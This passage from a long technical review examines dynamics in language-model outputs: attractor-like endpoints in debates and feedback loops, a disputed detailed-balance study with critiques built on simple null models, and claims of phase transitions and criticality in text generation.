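Here s_A and s_B are the endpoints that models A and B reach in self-play on the same topic, and m is A's endpoint when it debates B. A value of 0 means that A did not move toward its partner, and 1 means that it moved the full distance. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67, Nemotron 0.59 and Gemini Flash 0.54, but Claude Haiku averaged only 0.27. Every model paired with Haiku moved further toward Haiku than Haiku moved toward it. The difference was 0.04 with Qwen and 0.54 with Nemotron.

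Across 17 pairs, the two models' endpoints were on average 24 percent closer together than in self-play. The endpoints of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68 percent closer, while those of Grok and Gemini Flash were slightly further apart. Models also picked up habits from their partners, commenting more on the conversation after debating Haiku and flattering more after debating GPT-4o mini or Qwen.

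Some of the measured pull would appear even if the partner had no influence. Suppose a self-play debate happens to end on the side of A's region furthest from B. A second self-play debate would probably end nearer the middle, and so nearer to B, and the formula would count this as pull even though B took no part. The effect is largest for models whose endpoints vary most between runs, so they would look more easily influenced than they are. Replacing the mixed debate with a second self-play run would measure how much pull appears without a partner's influence.

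The distance could also decrease simply because two mixed-play endpoints come from the same conversation, while two self-play endpoints come from separate ones. If the mixed-play conversation has turned to costs, both final replies will be about costs. The transfer of habits such as commenting on the conversation is better evidence of influence, because it doesn't depend on where a single run ended.

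Endpoints also moved sideways, toward neither model's self-play endpoint, by 0.73 to 0.89 of the distance between those two endpoints. For every model, this sideways movement was larger than the pull toward the partner. Random variation between runs could produce much of it, and so could subjects that come up only when these two models talk to each other.

### How differently identical runs end

Kaplanski measured this random variation directly and was the only one of these researchers to insert text into established runs and then wait. In 37 experiments, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, loops ran for 30 steps and a clustering program sorted their recent text into groups. In the main loop, which appended text, the sampling floor was about 35 percent.

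A floor of 35 percent doesn't mean that runs wander freely. If a prompt leads to one group 77 percent of the time and to another 23 percent of the time, two runs will disagree with a probability of

1 − (0.77² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.35

Text generated from such a prompt is much more likely to settle into one basin than another, but the outcome isn't guaranteed. The square-root recipe's basins have an exact boundary at zero, whereas sampled text can fall into either of two basins from the same starting point.

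Kaplanski then inserted passages of 5 to 400 tokens that read like natural continuations of the text but led elsewhere. With passages of about 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences, half of the runs ended in a different group from an undisturbed run with the same prompt. With longer passages, this share levelled off near 67 percent. More than half of that switching would have happened without the insertion, and subtracting it leaves a largest effect of about 32 percentage points. Irrelevant or meaningless text had little effect in this loop.

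Two unrelated runs sometimes end in the same group by chance, so the plateau at 67 percent doesn't by itself show that the remaining runs resisted the insertion. If there were three equally common groups, unrelated runs would end in different groups two-thirds of the time, and a plateau at that level could mean that the insertion had erased all influence of the starting point.

### Movement and lasting departure

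Raw switching compares only the ends of two runs, so Kaplanski also followed each disturbed run. One measure counts the runs that jumped to a new group immediately after the insertion and ended outside their original group. A stricter measure counts only those that ended in the group they had jumped to. A run that jumps from group 1 to group 2 but ends in group 3 counts only under the first measure, because it left its old basin without settling in the new one.

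When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 36 percent of runs with a 400-token insertion ended outside their original group, and about 16 percent ended in the group they had jumped to. The second figure hardly changed as the insertion grew from 5 to 400 tokens. Much of the movement visible right after the insertion had therefore disappeared by the end.

This result depended heavily on how much of its history the loop kept. With a 12,000-character limit, the inserted text dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps. When Kaplanski let the loop keep its full history, about half of the runs stayed outside their original group after a 400-token insertion, and 75 to 80 percent did after a 1,500-token insertion. On the stricter measure, the share reached 51 percent at 1,500 tokens.

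Neither memory setting isolates the model's own tendency to return to a state after a disturbance. With full history, the model rereads the inserted passage at every step, so a lasting departure may only mean that the disturbance never ended. The model also rereads the earlier conversation, which may cause a return. With limited memory, the loop drops the oldest text first, so the earlier conversation is gone by the time the inserted passage is. If the run returns after that, the model can't be rereading the original conversation, but the replies written in between may have kept its subject in the context.

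With full history, about 96 percent of runs jumped to a new group after insertions of 1,500 tokens or more, but roughly a fifth of those were back in their original group at the end. More runs returned when a long insertion repeated one passage. Only 54 to 58 percent then stayed outside their original group, compared with 74 to 79 percent when the insertion combined different passages. Kaplanski suggests that the loop recovers more easily from a repetitive disturbance.

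Thirty steps can also be too few to judge where a run settles. On the stricter measure, the success rate fell from 51 percent at 1,500 tokens to 32 percent at 2,000. When Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, the rates became 53 and 46 percent, a difference within the range of chance. Without those extra steps, the original drop could have been mistaken for a special property of certain basins.

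### Switching that the update rule creates

In loops with a replace rule, inserted text overwrites the state, so a paraphrasing loop that receives a passage about gardening then paraphrases that passage. Nearly every run therefore switched, whatever the length of the inserted text, which at first made these loops seem extremely easy to redirect.

When Kaplanski showed the model the passage without saving it as the state, switching in the replace loops fell to between 12 and 32 percent, so the update rule accounted for 60 to 80 percentage points of the original rate. In appending loops, the same change made a difference of only 14 to 34 points, because adding a passage leaves the earlier text in place.

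These loops included paraphrasing, so the result partly supplies the disturbance test missing from Wang and colleagues' work. Most runs ended in the same group as an undisturbed run even after the model had seen foreign text. But the groups are coarse and a paraphrase is supposed to keep its subject, so a run could stay in its group because its subject hadn't changed, even if its wording had moved into a different cycle.

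Kaplanski repeated some of the work on GPT-4.1-nano, another OpenAI model, but did not test other companies' models. He describes the groups as practical measurements of where outputs land, not as proof that the model has attractors in a deeper sense. The stability he measured is a property of the model, the update rule and the memory combined.

### Attractors and recurring endpoints

An attractor has to draw in runs from many starting points and restore them after small disturbances.

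| Finding | Starting points | Return after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step paraphrase cycles | Many texts, each with its own pair of wordings | Alternation survives small edits, but a return to the same two wordings is unproven |
| Spiritual bliss | Many free conversations and some unrelated tasks | No test that interrupts a run and waits |
| Szeider's three patterns | One set of instructions | No test |
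| Model regions in debates | 20 topics, with and without assigned roles | No test |
| Kaplanski's groups | Several prompts and kinds of loop | Some runs return, depending on memory and the inserted text |

The paraphrase cycles come closest to meeting the definition of an attractor. The general pattern of alternating between two wordings meets it, since runs from many texts fall into this pattern and continue it despite edits, new prompts and changes of model. Whether a particular pair of wordings is an attractor remains open. Kaplanski's loops meet the definition in a weaker, probabilistic sense, because a disturbed run has some chance of returning to its loop, and that chance depends partly on the update rule.

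Spiritual bliss in Opus 4 is a strong candidate for a state of the model's own because it appeared even when prompts or tasks pointed elsewhere. In Opus 4.1 it was only one of several endings, since two conversations picked at random would both end in bliss about 10 percent of the time. The evidence doesn't show either model returning to bliss after an interruption, so it establishes only that bliss is a recurring endpoint. The same is true of the regions in Ko and Geiping's debates. Szeider's patterns are recurring behaviours under one prompt.

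A recurring endpoint is still enough to rule out simple tool behaviour. Haiku, for example, tends to discuss the conversation itself across different topics, wordings and seeds. Some of these regularities, however, may be only a house style.

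## Whether model outputs obey detailed balance, and what that would show

Recurring endpoints are regularities, but they are not a compact law that predicts how often a model will move from one output to another. The best-known attempt to find such a law is the detailed-balance study by Song and colleagues, based mainly at Peking University, which they posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. People cite this study against the stochastic parrot view more often than any other.

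### Equal traffic in both directions

Suppose a feedback loop shows a model one output, f, and asks for another. Let T(g←f) be the probability that the next output is g. If the loop runs long enough, each output f takes up a stable share of the run, π(f). The loop satisfies detailed balance if, for every pair of outputs,

π(f) × T(g←f) = π(g) × T(f←g)

Detailed balance means that moves from f to g are as frequent as moves from g to f. This is stricter than requiring each state's share to stay stable. On a one-way roundabout, for example, the number of cars in each quarter can stay the same even though every car drives clockwise.

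Song and colleagues express the condition with a potential, V, which gives each output a number, like a height on a map:

log [T(g←f) / T(f←g)] = βV(f) − βV(g)

Here β only sets the scale. With β = 1, if f leads to g eight times as readily as g leads to f, then f lies higher than g by log 8, or about 2.1. Combining the two formulas shows that the potential is the long-run share in another form:

βV(f) = −log π(f) + constant

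The most common outputs therefore have the lowest potential.

Heights have to be consistent around a loop. Someone who walks from f to g to h and back to f must climb exactly as far as they descend, which gives the closed-loop test:

T(g←f) × T(h←g) × T(f←h) = T(h←f) × T(g←h) × T(f←g)

The test doesn't require knowing the shares or the potential, but it needs at least three outputs. With only two, detailed balance always holds, because the loop must move back before it can repeat a move. The two-step paraphrase cycles that Wang and colleagues found are therefore compatible with detailed balance, even though they alternate strictly.

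To estimate the potential, Song and colleagues choose the heights that minimize a quantity they call the action, which adds up

exp(−β(V(f) − V(g)) / 2) × T(g←f)

over all pairs of outputs. Uphill moves add a lot to this sum and downhill moves add little, so a low action means that the moves have a strong overall direction. A program can fit heights in this way even to data that violate detailed balance. The evidence for the law is how well the fitted heights reproduce the ratios between the two directions.

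### Words that add up to 100

In the first experiment, the model receives a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and has to produce another such word. ATTITUDE is one, since 1 + 20 + 20 + 9 + 20 + 21 + 4 + 5 = 100. In about 20,000 attempts each, Claude produced 5 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 nano produced 645.

Claude strongly preferred ATTITUDE. In the revised data, PERSONAL led to ATTITUDE in all 3,500 recorded cases, while ATTITUDE led to PERSONAL in 31 of 3,542. This puts PERSONAL higher by log(3,542 / 31), or about 4.7. But PERSONAL had no moves to or from any other word, so this difference in height fits the data by construction. No three of Claude's words had moves in both directions between every pair, so Claude's results can't be used to test detailed balance.

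Gemini's results can barely test detailed balance, because only five of its words had a finite potential, and five words form at most ten triplets. Song and colleagues tested 140 triplets and found the two directions around each one equal within the estimated errors, so nearly all of these triplets must have come from GPT-5 nano. That model's fitted potential deviated systematically from detailed balance among its less common words.

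The revision adds an experiment that runs the loop for ten steps from each of 100 starting words, including rare words and strings such as TTTTT.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached ATTITUDE | 89 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Average steps to get there | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| ATTITUDE's share of valid outputs | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Next most common word | TURKEY, 16.6% | DISCIPLINE, 45.9% |
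| Outputs that were valid | 15.7% | 75.3% |

Nearly all of Gemini's valid outputs were ATTITUDE or DISCIPLINE. The task rules out repeating the given word, so the loop alternates between the two, much as the paraphrases did. The prompt contains only the current word, so replacing that word partway through a run would be the same as starting a new run from the replacement. Runs from nearly every starting word reached ATTITUDE, which is good evidence of an attractor.

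The attractor may come from a memorized answer. A motivational slogan that has circulated online for many years scores words the same way and concludes that ATTITUDE is worth 100 percent. A model that has seen the slogan can produce ATTITUDE without searching for a word that fits.

### Formulas for flow in rough pipes

In the second experiment, an agent called IdeaSearchFitter showed a language model a formula and asked for a new one that fit measurements of flow in rough pipes. Ten runs produced 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas, and 2,551 of those formulas were the starting point of more than one transition.

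Differences in the fitted potential had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithms of the observed ratios. Song and colleagues also found 620 triplets of formulas in which every transition had occurred at least twice, and the two directions around these loops roughly agreed. Of the more probable transitions, 69.56 percent went to a formula with a lower potential.

They then used a search program with 16 language models to look for an explicit recipe that computes a formula's potential from its text. The best one adds penalties and bonuses for features such as length, nested brackets and the number of free parameters. A flat potential would have an action of 1. The recipe lowered this to 0.47, and fitting a separate height to each formula lowered it to 0.15. Fairly simple features of the written formula account for much of the direction in the agent's moves, which gives little support to the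 idea that the potential reflects more than surface patterns.

### From a law to a tendency

The first version of the abstract announced a statistical discovery of detailed balance and described it as, to the researchers' knowledge, the first macroscopic physical law found in how language models generate text. The revised abstract reports only "evidence consistent with a tendency toward detailed balance", and the revision replaces the term "law" with "effective macroscopic description". The revised supplement also acknowledges that an ordinary transformer has no explicit energy function, so an analyst has to reconstruct one afterwards.

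Both versions suggest that models may learn potential functions rather than rules, but detailed balance doesn't support this contrast. For example, if a program's only rule is to replace a randomly chosen letter with any other letter, all equally likely, it satisfies detailed balance because each change is as likely as its reverse.

### A machine that ignores its input

Imagine a machine that pays no attention to what it receives. Whatever the input, it outputs A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. Its probabilities around the loop are:

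- A to B to C to A: 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.018
- A to C to B to A: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.018

The same three frequencies appear in both products, so the machine satisfies detailed balance exactly. Its potential is minus the logarithm of the frequency, or about 0.51 for A, 1.20 for B and 2.30 for C. The HackerNoon article that presented detailed balance as the opposite of a stochastic parrot also said that "a parrot repeats based on frequency", and this machine does only that.

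Suppose a planner repeatedly plans a task (A), carries it out (B) and checks the result (C). At each step it moves forward with probability 0.8, goes back a stage with probability 0.1 and stays where it is with probability 0.1. The product of the transition probabilities around the cycle is 0.8³ = 0.512 forward and 0.1³ = 0.001 backward. The planner violates detailed balance by a factor of 512 because it works through its stages in order. The three stages are equally common, so the best-fitting potential is flat and doesn't show which way the planner moves.

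Song and colleagues could fairly object that real models respond to their input, while the frequency machine doesn't. In their first set of Claude data, BUZZY led to TURKEY in 238 of 4,097 attempts, while PERSONAL never led to TURKEY in nearly 4,000. A machine that ignored its input would have produced TURKEY at about the same rate in both cases.

But a machine that responds to its input only through word co-occurrence can pass the test too. Suppose a program counts how often words appear near each other, regardless of order, and finds "cup" with "tea" 6 times, "tea" with "milk" 3 times and "milk" with "cup" once. It then moves from each word to another in proportion to these counts. From "cup" it goes to "tea" with probability 6/7 and to "milk" with probability 1/7. Around the loop, the products are:

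- cup to tea to milk to cup: 6/7 × 3/9 × 1/4 = 1/14
- cup to milk to tea to cup: 1/7 × 3/4 × 6/9 = 1/14

Co-occurrence is symmetric, since "cup" appears near "tea" exactly as often as "tea" appears near "cup". Song and colleagues explain more generally in their revised supplement that detailed balance restricts the imbalance between the two directions of a transition but leaves the strength of the link between two outputs free. Co-occurrence is the main example of a surface pattern in the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, so a system that fits the hypothesis can satisfy detailed balance.

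Detailed balance doesn't separate stochastic parrots from goal-directed systems, because simple statistical systems can violate it and systems built to pursue a goal can satisfy it. The Sam table violates it, since "am" often follows "I" but "I" never directly follows "am" within a sentence. The Metropolis algorithm, which physicists have used since the 1950s, searches for low-energy arrangements of particles by accepting every change that lowers the energy and only some of those that raise it. Its designers chose this rule to satisfy detailed balance.

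A majority of downhill moves doesn't show this either, because the frequency machine can produce one too. Suppose it starts equally often from A, B and C. Counting only moves to a different output, the downhill ones (B to A, C to A and C to B) have a total weight of 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5, and the uphill ones 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. So 75 percent of these moves go downhill, slightly more than the 69.56 percent in the formula experiment, where the settings also made the program choose its starting formulas almost uniformly. If the machine instead started from each output as often as it produces that output, half of these moves would go downhill, as detailed balance requires.

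Reversible transitions can also result from inference. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes chains in which each learner infers a hypothesis from some data and then generates the data for the next learner. If the learners follow Bayes's rule, which combines prior expectations with evidence, the chain converges to those prior expectations. The chain is a Gibbs sampler, and its moves from one hypothesis to the next satisfy detailed balance. A model that inferred what kind of word fits the prompt and then sampled a word of that kind could pass the test for the same reason, so passing is compatible with both blind repetition and sensible inference.

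### Mice, brains and films played backwards

In the study of animal behaviour, detailed balance is the null model. In *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) ask whether a film of an animal would look strange if played backwards. If the animal's behaviour satisfies detailed balance, nobody could tell which way the film was running. Their simplest model, like the frequency machine, draws each action at random regardless of the current one. They call it a bad model of behaviour because it leaves out the order of actions.

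They measure departures from detailed balance by the entropy production rate, which is zero when detailed balance holds. For a ring of equally common states with forward rate a and backward rate b, it is

(a − b) × log₂(a / b)

For the planner, this gives 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 bits per step. Vastola and Rajan calculated the rate for a model fitted to the behaviour of mice in an open enclosure. The rate was above zero in all five of the mice's underlying states, including grooming and exploring, and was about twice as high in social engagement as in the others.

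Brain research suggests the same. *Information entropy dynamics, self-organization, and cybernetical neuroscience* describes a brain that keeps detailed balance at rest and breaks it during physical or cognitive tasks. *Large-scale cortical functional networks are organized in structured cycles* cites earlier findings that the brain departs further from detailed balance as the level of consciousness and mental effort rise. On these accounts, we would expect goal-directed activity to violate detailed balance, which is the opposite of the popular inference from Song and colleagues' result.

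*A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models* (2026) argues that a model that predicts motion, rhythm or sequence must break detailed balance. In one demonstration, a trained attention model followed a spiral correctly. When the researchers made its attention symmetric, so that any two positions influenced each other equally, the predicted path shrank toward the centre without rotating.

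A waterwheel also breaks detailed balance, so breaking it is not a sign of intelligence. The comparison with the brain is also loose, because brain activity runs continuously, whereas the word experiment consists of separate requests to a model with fixed weights.

### Loops that never enter the test

A triplet enters the closed-loop test only if the researchers observed all six transitions between its members. This selection favours reversible loops, because backward transitions are rare in a strongly one-way loop. Suppose there are 20 attempts from each output and every transition has to occur at least twice, as in the formula experiment. A loop in which all six transitions have a probability of 0.3 would qualify about 95 percent of the time, and the planner less than a quarter of the time. If the planner's backward probability were 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would qualify about five times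 in a million.

The test left out most of the distinct transitions because they occurred in only one direction. These made up 8,805 of the 9,473 distinct transitions in GPT-5 nano's word experiment and 18,935 of the 21,697 in the formula experiment.

Song and colleagues reply in their supplement that most of these one-way transitions occurred only once, so the reverse may not have turned up yet. They also check whether the fitted potential allows for the missing moves. If a reverse move never occurs in 50 attempts, its probability is probably not much above 1/50, which limits how far uphill in the potential the observed move can go. Most of the one-way pairs are consistent with this limit. The reply is reasonable, but the unobserved reverse moves don't favor either conclusion about balance.

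The loops that did qualify often rest on very few observations. On average, each distinct transition occurred only about twice in either experiment. If all six transitions in a loop occurred exactly twice, the standard error of the difference between the logarithms of the two products would be roughly

√(6 × 1/2) ≈ 1.7

The planner's difference is log 512, or 6.2, so the test would still detect it. A milder one-way tendency, with forward probabilities of 0.4 and backward probabilities of 0.2, gives a difference of log 8, or 2.1, which is only about 1.2 standard errors. The test can therefore rule out strong circulation in the loops it covers but would often miss a moderate amount. The 620 triplets share many transitions, so they are not independent tests.

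A better experiment would choose the triplets in advance and sample from each member thousands of times. With an open-weight model that answers in a single word, a researcher could instead calculate every transition probability directly from the token probabilities. This would eliminate sampling error, and no pair would be excluded for lack of observations.

### A potential fitted and checked on the same moves

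The correlation of 0.92 has a different weakness. Song and colleagues fitted the potential once, to all the data, and then compared it with the same data. The fit has a separate adjustable height for each of the 2,551 formulas that served as starting points more than once, whereas at most 1,381 pairs of formulas had moves in both directions. The one-way moves also constrain the heights, so a good match isn't automatic, but with this many adjustable numbers, some of the match would occur even without a law.

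Their check with a different version of the action gave almost the same potential, so the result doesn't depend much on the fitting formula. But the check doesn't test the potential on moves left out of the fit. They could do that by fitting the potential to eight of the agent's ten runs and predicting the ratios in the other two. The closed-loop test doesn't have this problem, because it uses no fitted heights.

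The supplement also estimates each output's frequency with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links between them, and compares the potential with minus the logarithm of that frequency. The correlation is 0.97. Detailed balance predicts a close match, which also means that the potential very nearly ranks outputs by how often they come up. The mathematics gives no reason to think that it also encodes correctness or a goal.

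The revision includes random agents as controls, with floor and ceiling values for the statistics, which help show how much agreement can come from noise. For the stochastic parrot dispute, the most useful controls would be the frequency machine and the co-occurrence machine, with frequencies and counts taken from real data. Both satisfy detailed balance exactly, so a language model couldn't do better than either of them on this test.

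### Whether the present output is the whole state

Both the closed-loop test and the potential assume that the process is memoryless, meaning the next output depends only on the present one. The word experiment comes close to this because each request contains only a fixed template and one word, and the model's weights don't change. Many of the outputs were invalid, but discarding them doesn't bias the loop test. If only a tenth of the attempts from f give a valid word, discarding the failures multiplies the probability of every move out of f by ten. Each direction around a loop through f includes one such move, so the products for both directions increase by the same factor.

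The assumption is less secure for the formula agent, which keeps a database of earlier formulas. Song and colleagues limited each prompt to one example so that a formula could serve as the state, but they also switched on an option that gives richer prompts. If the rest of the prompt changes during a run, the same formula can have different successors early and late, and probabilities averaged over the whole run may not describe any single stage. A researcher could check this by taking a formula that appears many times and testing whether the formula before it helps to predict the one after it.

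The memoryless assumption clearly fails if each token is treated as a state. Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, points out that a transformer draws each token from a summary of all the preceding text. Zekri and colleagues showed that treating the whole context as the state restores the memoryless property. But a growing context can't return to a shorter one, so detailed balance fails trivially until the context window is full. Any claim that a language model satisfies detailed balance therefore has to specify what counts as a state.

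### Texts in reverse

Sagawa developed a measure of irreversibility that doesn't need the memoryless assumption. It compares the probability a model gives a text with the probability it gives the same text in reverse. When Sagawa reversed the order of the tokens, the result mostly reflected the broken syntax. When he reversed the order of the sentences instead, irreversibility tended to be higher for texts in which each sentence describes a consequence of the one before than for texts with no causal order. He found this tendency in both GPT-2 and a larger Qwen3 model.

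Taguchi (2026), in *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production*, re-examined the sentence measure using all 24 orders of each four-sentence text. Sagawa's procedure adds a space at the start of the text. Most tokenizers encode a word differently when a space precedes it, so without the added space, rearranged sentences begin with the wrong kind of token. With the space, causal order accounted for 71 to 93 percent of how highly the five models ranked the written order. Without it, the figure fell to between 0 and 21 percent, which is why the first version of Taguchi's paper reached the opposite conclusion.

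The corrected measure separates causal from non-causal texts, but Taguchi argues that this doesn't make it an entropy production. He tested another quantity on models that can fill in a masked text from left to right or from right to left. This quantity compares the probabilities of the same text under the two orders and is zero for any model whose predictions are consistent, so it behaves more like a physical measure of irreversibility. It separated the two kinds of text only weakly. A measure can therefore detect a real difference between texts without being the physical quantity it is named after. Similarly, a potential that matches a ranking by frequency may not be a potential in the physical sense.

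Sagawa and Taguchi study whole texts rather than loops of outputs, so their results neither replicate nor rebut those of Song and colleagues. No independent replication or direct rebuttal seems to have appeared by early December 2026. For their revision, Song and colleagues repeated part of the word experiment with a newer Claude model, and ATTITUDE again had the lowest potential.

### Uses for a balanced loop

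If detailed balance holds even approximately, a researcher could use five of the six transition probabilities in a triplet to estimate the sixth, even when that transition is too rare to observe in a small sample, and then check the estimate with a larger one. The researcher could also use the potential to predict what fraction of a long run each output would make up, without waiting for the run to settle.

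Song and colleagues, who are more interested in designing agents, consider one that generates ten candidates and moves to a new output only if at least n of them agree on it. When the individual probabilities are small, this raises the ratio between the probabilities of moving each way between two outputs to roughly the nth power, much as a lower temperature would. If the probabilities are 0.3 one way and 0.15 the other, the ratio is 2 to 1. Requiring seven of ten candidates to agree raises it to about 79 to 1, but even the more likely move then succeeds in only about 1 percent of rounds. They suggest making moves strongly directional for familiar tasks and weakly directional for exploratory ones, where the model's usual preferences can get in the way.

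Departures from detailed balance may be more informative. Song and colleagues speculate that they could reveal overfitting, in which a model learns narrow local strategies instead of a general pattern. A more immediate use would be to find loops that an agent keeps going round in the same direction. These might be productive cycles of planning and checking, or repetition that wastes computation without making progress, and a developer would have to read the outputs to find out which.

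## Phase transitions, criticality and chaos in text generation

Researchers have looked for laws other than detailed balance in language models. Some come from the physics of materials that change state, and others from the physics of systems that magnify small disturbances, such as the weather.

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the overall behaviour of a large system when a setting such as temperature passes a threshold. Ice melting is an example. The change is gradual in a small system and gets sharper as the system grows. Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system has a phase transition.

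A critical point is a threshold between two phases, where even distant parts of a system become correlated. Iron reaches one at about 770 °C, where it loses its magnetism.

A power law relates two quantities through a fixed exponent. If the correlation between two words is proportional to r^(−0.5), where r is the distance between them, then quadrupling the distance always halves the correlation. Correlations follow power laws at critical points and usually fall off much faster elsewhere.

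Sensitive dependence on starting conditions means that tiny differences grow exponentially. A difference of 0.0001 that doubles at every step passes 0.1 after ten steps. Physicists call a deterministic system chaotic if it has this property and its states stay within bounds.

### From loops to word salad

Small language models repeat themselves at low temperatures and produce nonsense at high ones. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, tested whether a phase transition separates these two behaviors. They used a 160-million-parameter version of the open model Pythia to generate 10,000 texts at each temperature and length. They then replaced every word with its part of speech and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicts another at a later position.

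At temperature 0.4, this correlation levelled off above zero, however far apart the words were. At temperature 1 it followed a power law, with an exponent of about −0.2, and at 1.6 it fell faster. To check whether the change sharpens with size, they calculated

τ = N × variance of m

where N is the length of the text and m is the share of its words that are proper nouns. Below a temperature of about 1, τ grew in proportion to N. Above it, τ levelled off.

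To illustrate this growth, suppose first that each word has a 20 percent chance of being a proper noun, independently of the others. The variance of m is then 0.16/N, and τ is 0.16 at any length. If instead half of the texts get stuck in loops with 10 percent proper nouns and the other half in loops with 30 percent, the variance is 0.01 at any length, so τ rises from 2.56 at 256 words to 10.24 at 1,024.

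The result also held for larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and for small models of Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. It was absent from the untrained network and appeared around training step 128 of 143,000. The untrained network has the same softmax and temperature setting, so temperature sampling alone doesn't produce the transition.

The transition can't be exact in a fixed model, though. Zekri and colleagues' theorem implies that a model with a finite context window eventually leaves any loop at any temperature above zero, so τ must stop growing at some text length. The evidence supports a change that sharpens as texts get longer, up to the tested limit of about 1,000 words. Nakaishi and colleagues also note that some modern models rarely repeat themselves even well below temperature 1, perhaps because their loops would appear only in much longer texts.

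They conclude that human language itself is critical, partly because the model predicted human text best near temperature 1. But pretraining minimizes the loss at temperature 1, so one would expect this result with or without a critical point. They also attribute the transition to the language the model learned, so it only weakly supports the claim that the model has dynamics of its own.

### Power laws without a critical point

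Correlations in human text follow power laws, so a model that copies human text well should reproduce them. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) built a null model to find out how temperature affects such correlations. Their artificial language has 16 symbols. Each text starts from a single symbol, which produces two symbols, each of which produces two more, until the tenth level has 1,024. They can calculate the exact probability of every next symbol, so the experiment needs no neural network or training.

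The correlations followed a power law at every temperature tested. As the temperature rose, they smoothly became weaker and decayed more steeply. They never clearly switched to exponential decay. They also never levelled off above zero, unlike the correlations in Pythia's repetitive texts.

The tree explains why. In a simplified version with two symbols, the correlation between two positions is multiplied by a factor q for every branch on the path between them, and doubling the distance in the text adds only about two branches. If q is 0.8, each doubling multiplies the correlation by 0.64. A correlation that shrinks by a constant factor per doubling follows a power law, so the tree produces one without needing a special temperature.

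A power law in generated text is therefore not evidence of a critical point. This null model does not refute the Pythia result, which is also based on the levelling off and the growth of τ. The two studies did, however, measure correlations differently.

### Finding the temperature of the change

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, developed a way to find transitions without choosing in advance which property of the text to track. They use next-token probabilities to measure the statistical distance between output distributions as a setting changes, and look for abrupt changes. According to Nakaishi and colleagues, Arnold's team found singular behaviour in a quantity analogous to energy as the temperature varied.

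A peak in such a distance doesn't by itself show a phase transition, because even a single choice between two tokens has a temperature at which its probabilities change fastest. If the tokens' scores differ by 1, the less likely token's probability is 1 / (1 + exp(1/T)), which rises most steeply at a temperature T of about 0.42. A single choice has no phases, so a peak counts as a transition only if it sharpens as the text gets longer.

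Johnson and colleagues also studied temperature more broadly, using five prompts to generate 12,000 continuations of up to 300 tokens from four GPT-2 models, six Pythia models and Llama 3.1. A program compared the sentences within each continuation and sorted the continuations into a repetitive group and a "complex/noisy" group. In every model, the noisy share passed one half at a temperature between 0.425 and 0.562. At temperature 1, it averaged 93 percent.

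They describe this as population inversion, a term for a physical system with more particles in a higher energy level than in a lower one. Their evidence includes a peak in the entropy of the split between the groups:

S = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

For q = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.93, the entropy is 0.33, 0.69 and 0.25. It peaks at q = 0.5 by definition, so any sampler that goes from mostly repetitive to mostly varied text will show both the peak and the inversion. The paper doesn't test whether the change sharpens with length, so the claim of a new physical transition fails against this null model.

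Eleven models of very different sizes crossed over within a narrow range of temperatures. On one prompt, Llama most often got stuck at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.8, but not when it almost always chose the top-scoring token. A little randomness had increased repetition, though it usually reduces it. The most likely path may have happened to miss a loop that sampled runs could fall into.

The temperature at which the change appears depends heavily on the measure. Johnson and colleagues put it near 0.5 and Nakaishi and colleagues put it near 1, even though both studies include five of the same Pythia models. Kühn and Rosenow cite an earlier study of GPT-2 that found a transition near 0.1. If these studies measured a single transition, their estimates should converge on one temperature as the texts get longer, but nobody has shown that they do.

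Even a close match with physics can be a coincidence. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed copies of a language model on square grids and measured how the peak in the group's fluctuations grew with the size of the grid. For Phi-4-mini, the exponent was 1.75, with an uncertainty of 0.13, which matches the exact value of 1.75 for the two-dimensional Ising model, the textbook model of a magnet. The exponents for Llama 3.1 and Mistral were 1.02 and 2.01. The paper rules out real criticality because the measurements did not support the kind of influence between agents that it would require.

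### Reasoning at a critical point

Some systems reach a critical point without anyone adjusting a control, which physicists call self-organized criticality. In the standard example, grains of sand fall one by one onto a pile until avalanches of all sizes keep its slope roughly constant. In *PLDR-LLMs Reason at Self-Organized Criticality*, Gokden (2026) claims that a family of language models acquires reasoning in this way.

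PLDR-LLMs are transformers with an extra block of learned numbers, called a tensor, in their attention mechanism. Gokden trained ten with 110 million parameters each, varying the learning rate and warm-up period. Five "near-critical" models wrote readable text and averaged 41 to 43 percent on six benchmarks. Two "sub-critical" models wrote random words and averaged about 35 percent. GPT-Neo, an ordinary model of similar size, averaged 42 percent.

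Gokden's order parameter measures how much the tensor changes between runs, relative to its average size. It was below 0.03 in all the near-critical models, and 16 and 47 in the two sub-critical ones. Gokden proposes using it to measure reasoning without the need for benchmarks.

But a tensor that ignores its input also scores zero. As Gokden explains, ordinary attention is equivalent to fixing this tensor in advance, so an ordinary transformer with random weights would score a perfect zero even though it couldn't reason. The term "self-organized" doesn't fit either, because Gokden had to find suitable pairs of learning rate and warm-up. Gokden also didn't vary the models' size or measure whether correlations grow with it.

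The equations also suggest a more mundane explanation. The network seems to compute the tensor from the entire training text, including the tokens it is supposed to predict, and to hide later tokens only afterward. A tensor that varies with the text could therefore leak information about the answers, which would lower the training loss but leave the model unable to write sensible new text. Gokden does report that the models that wrote random words had the lower training loss. A constant tensor can't leak this information. One could test this explanation by changing a late token and checking whether earlier predictions change.

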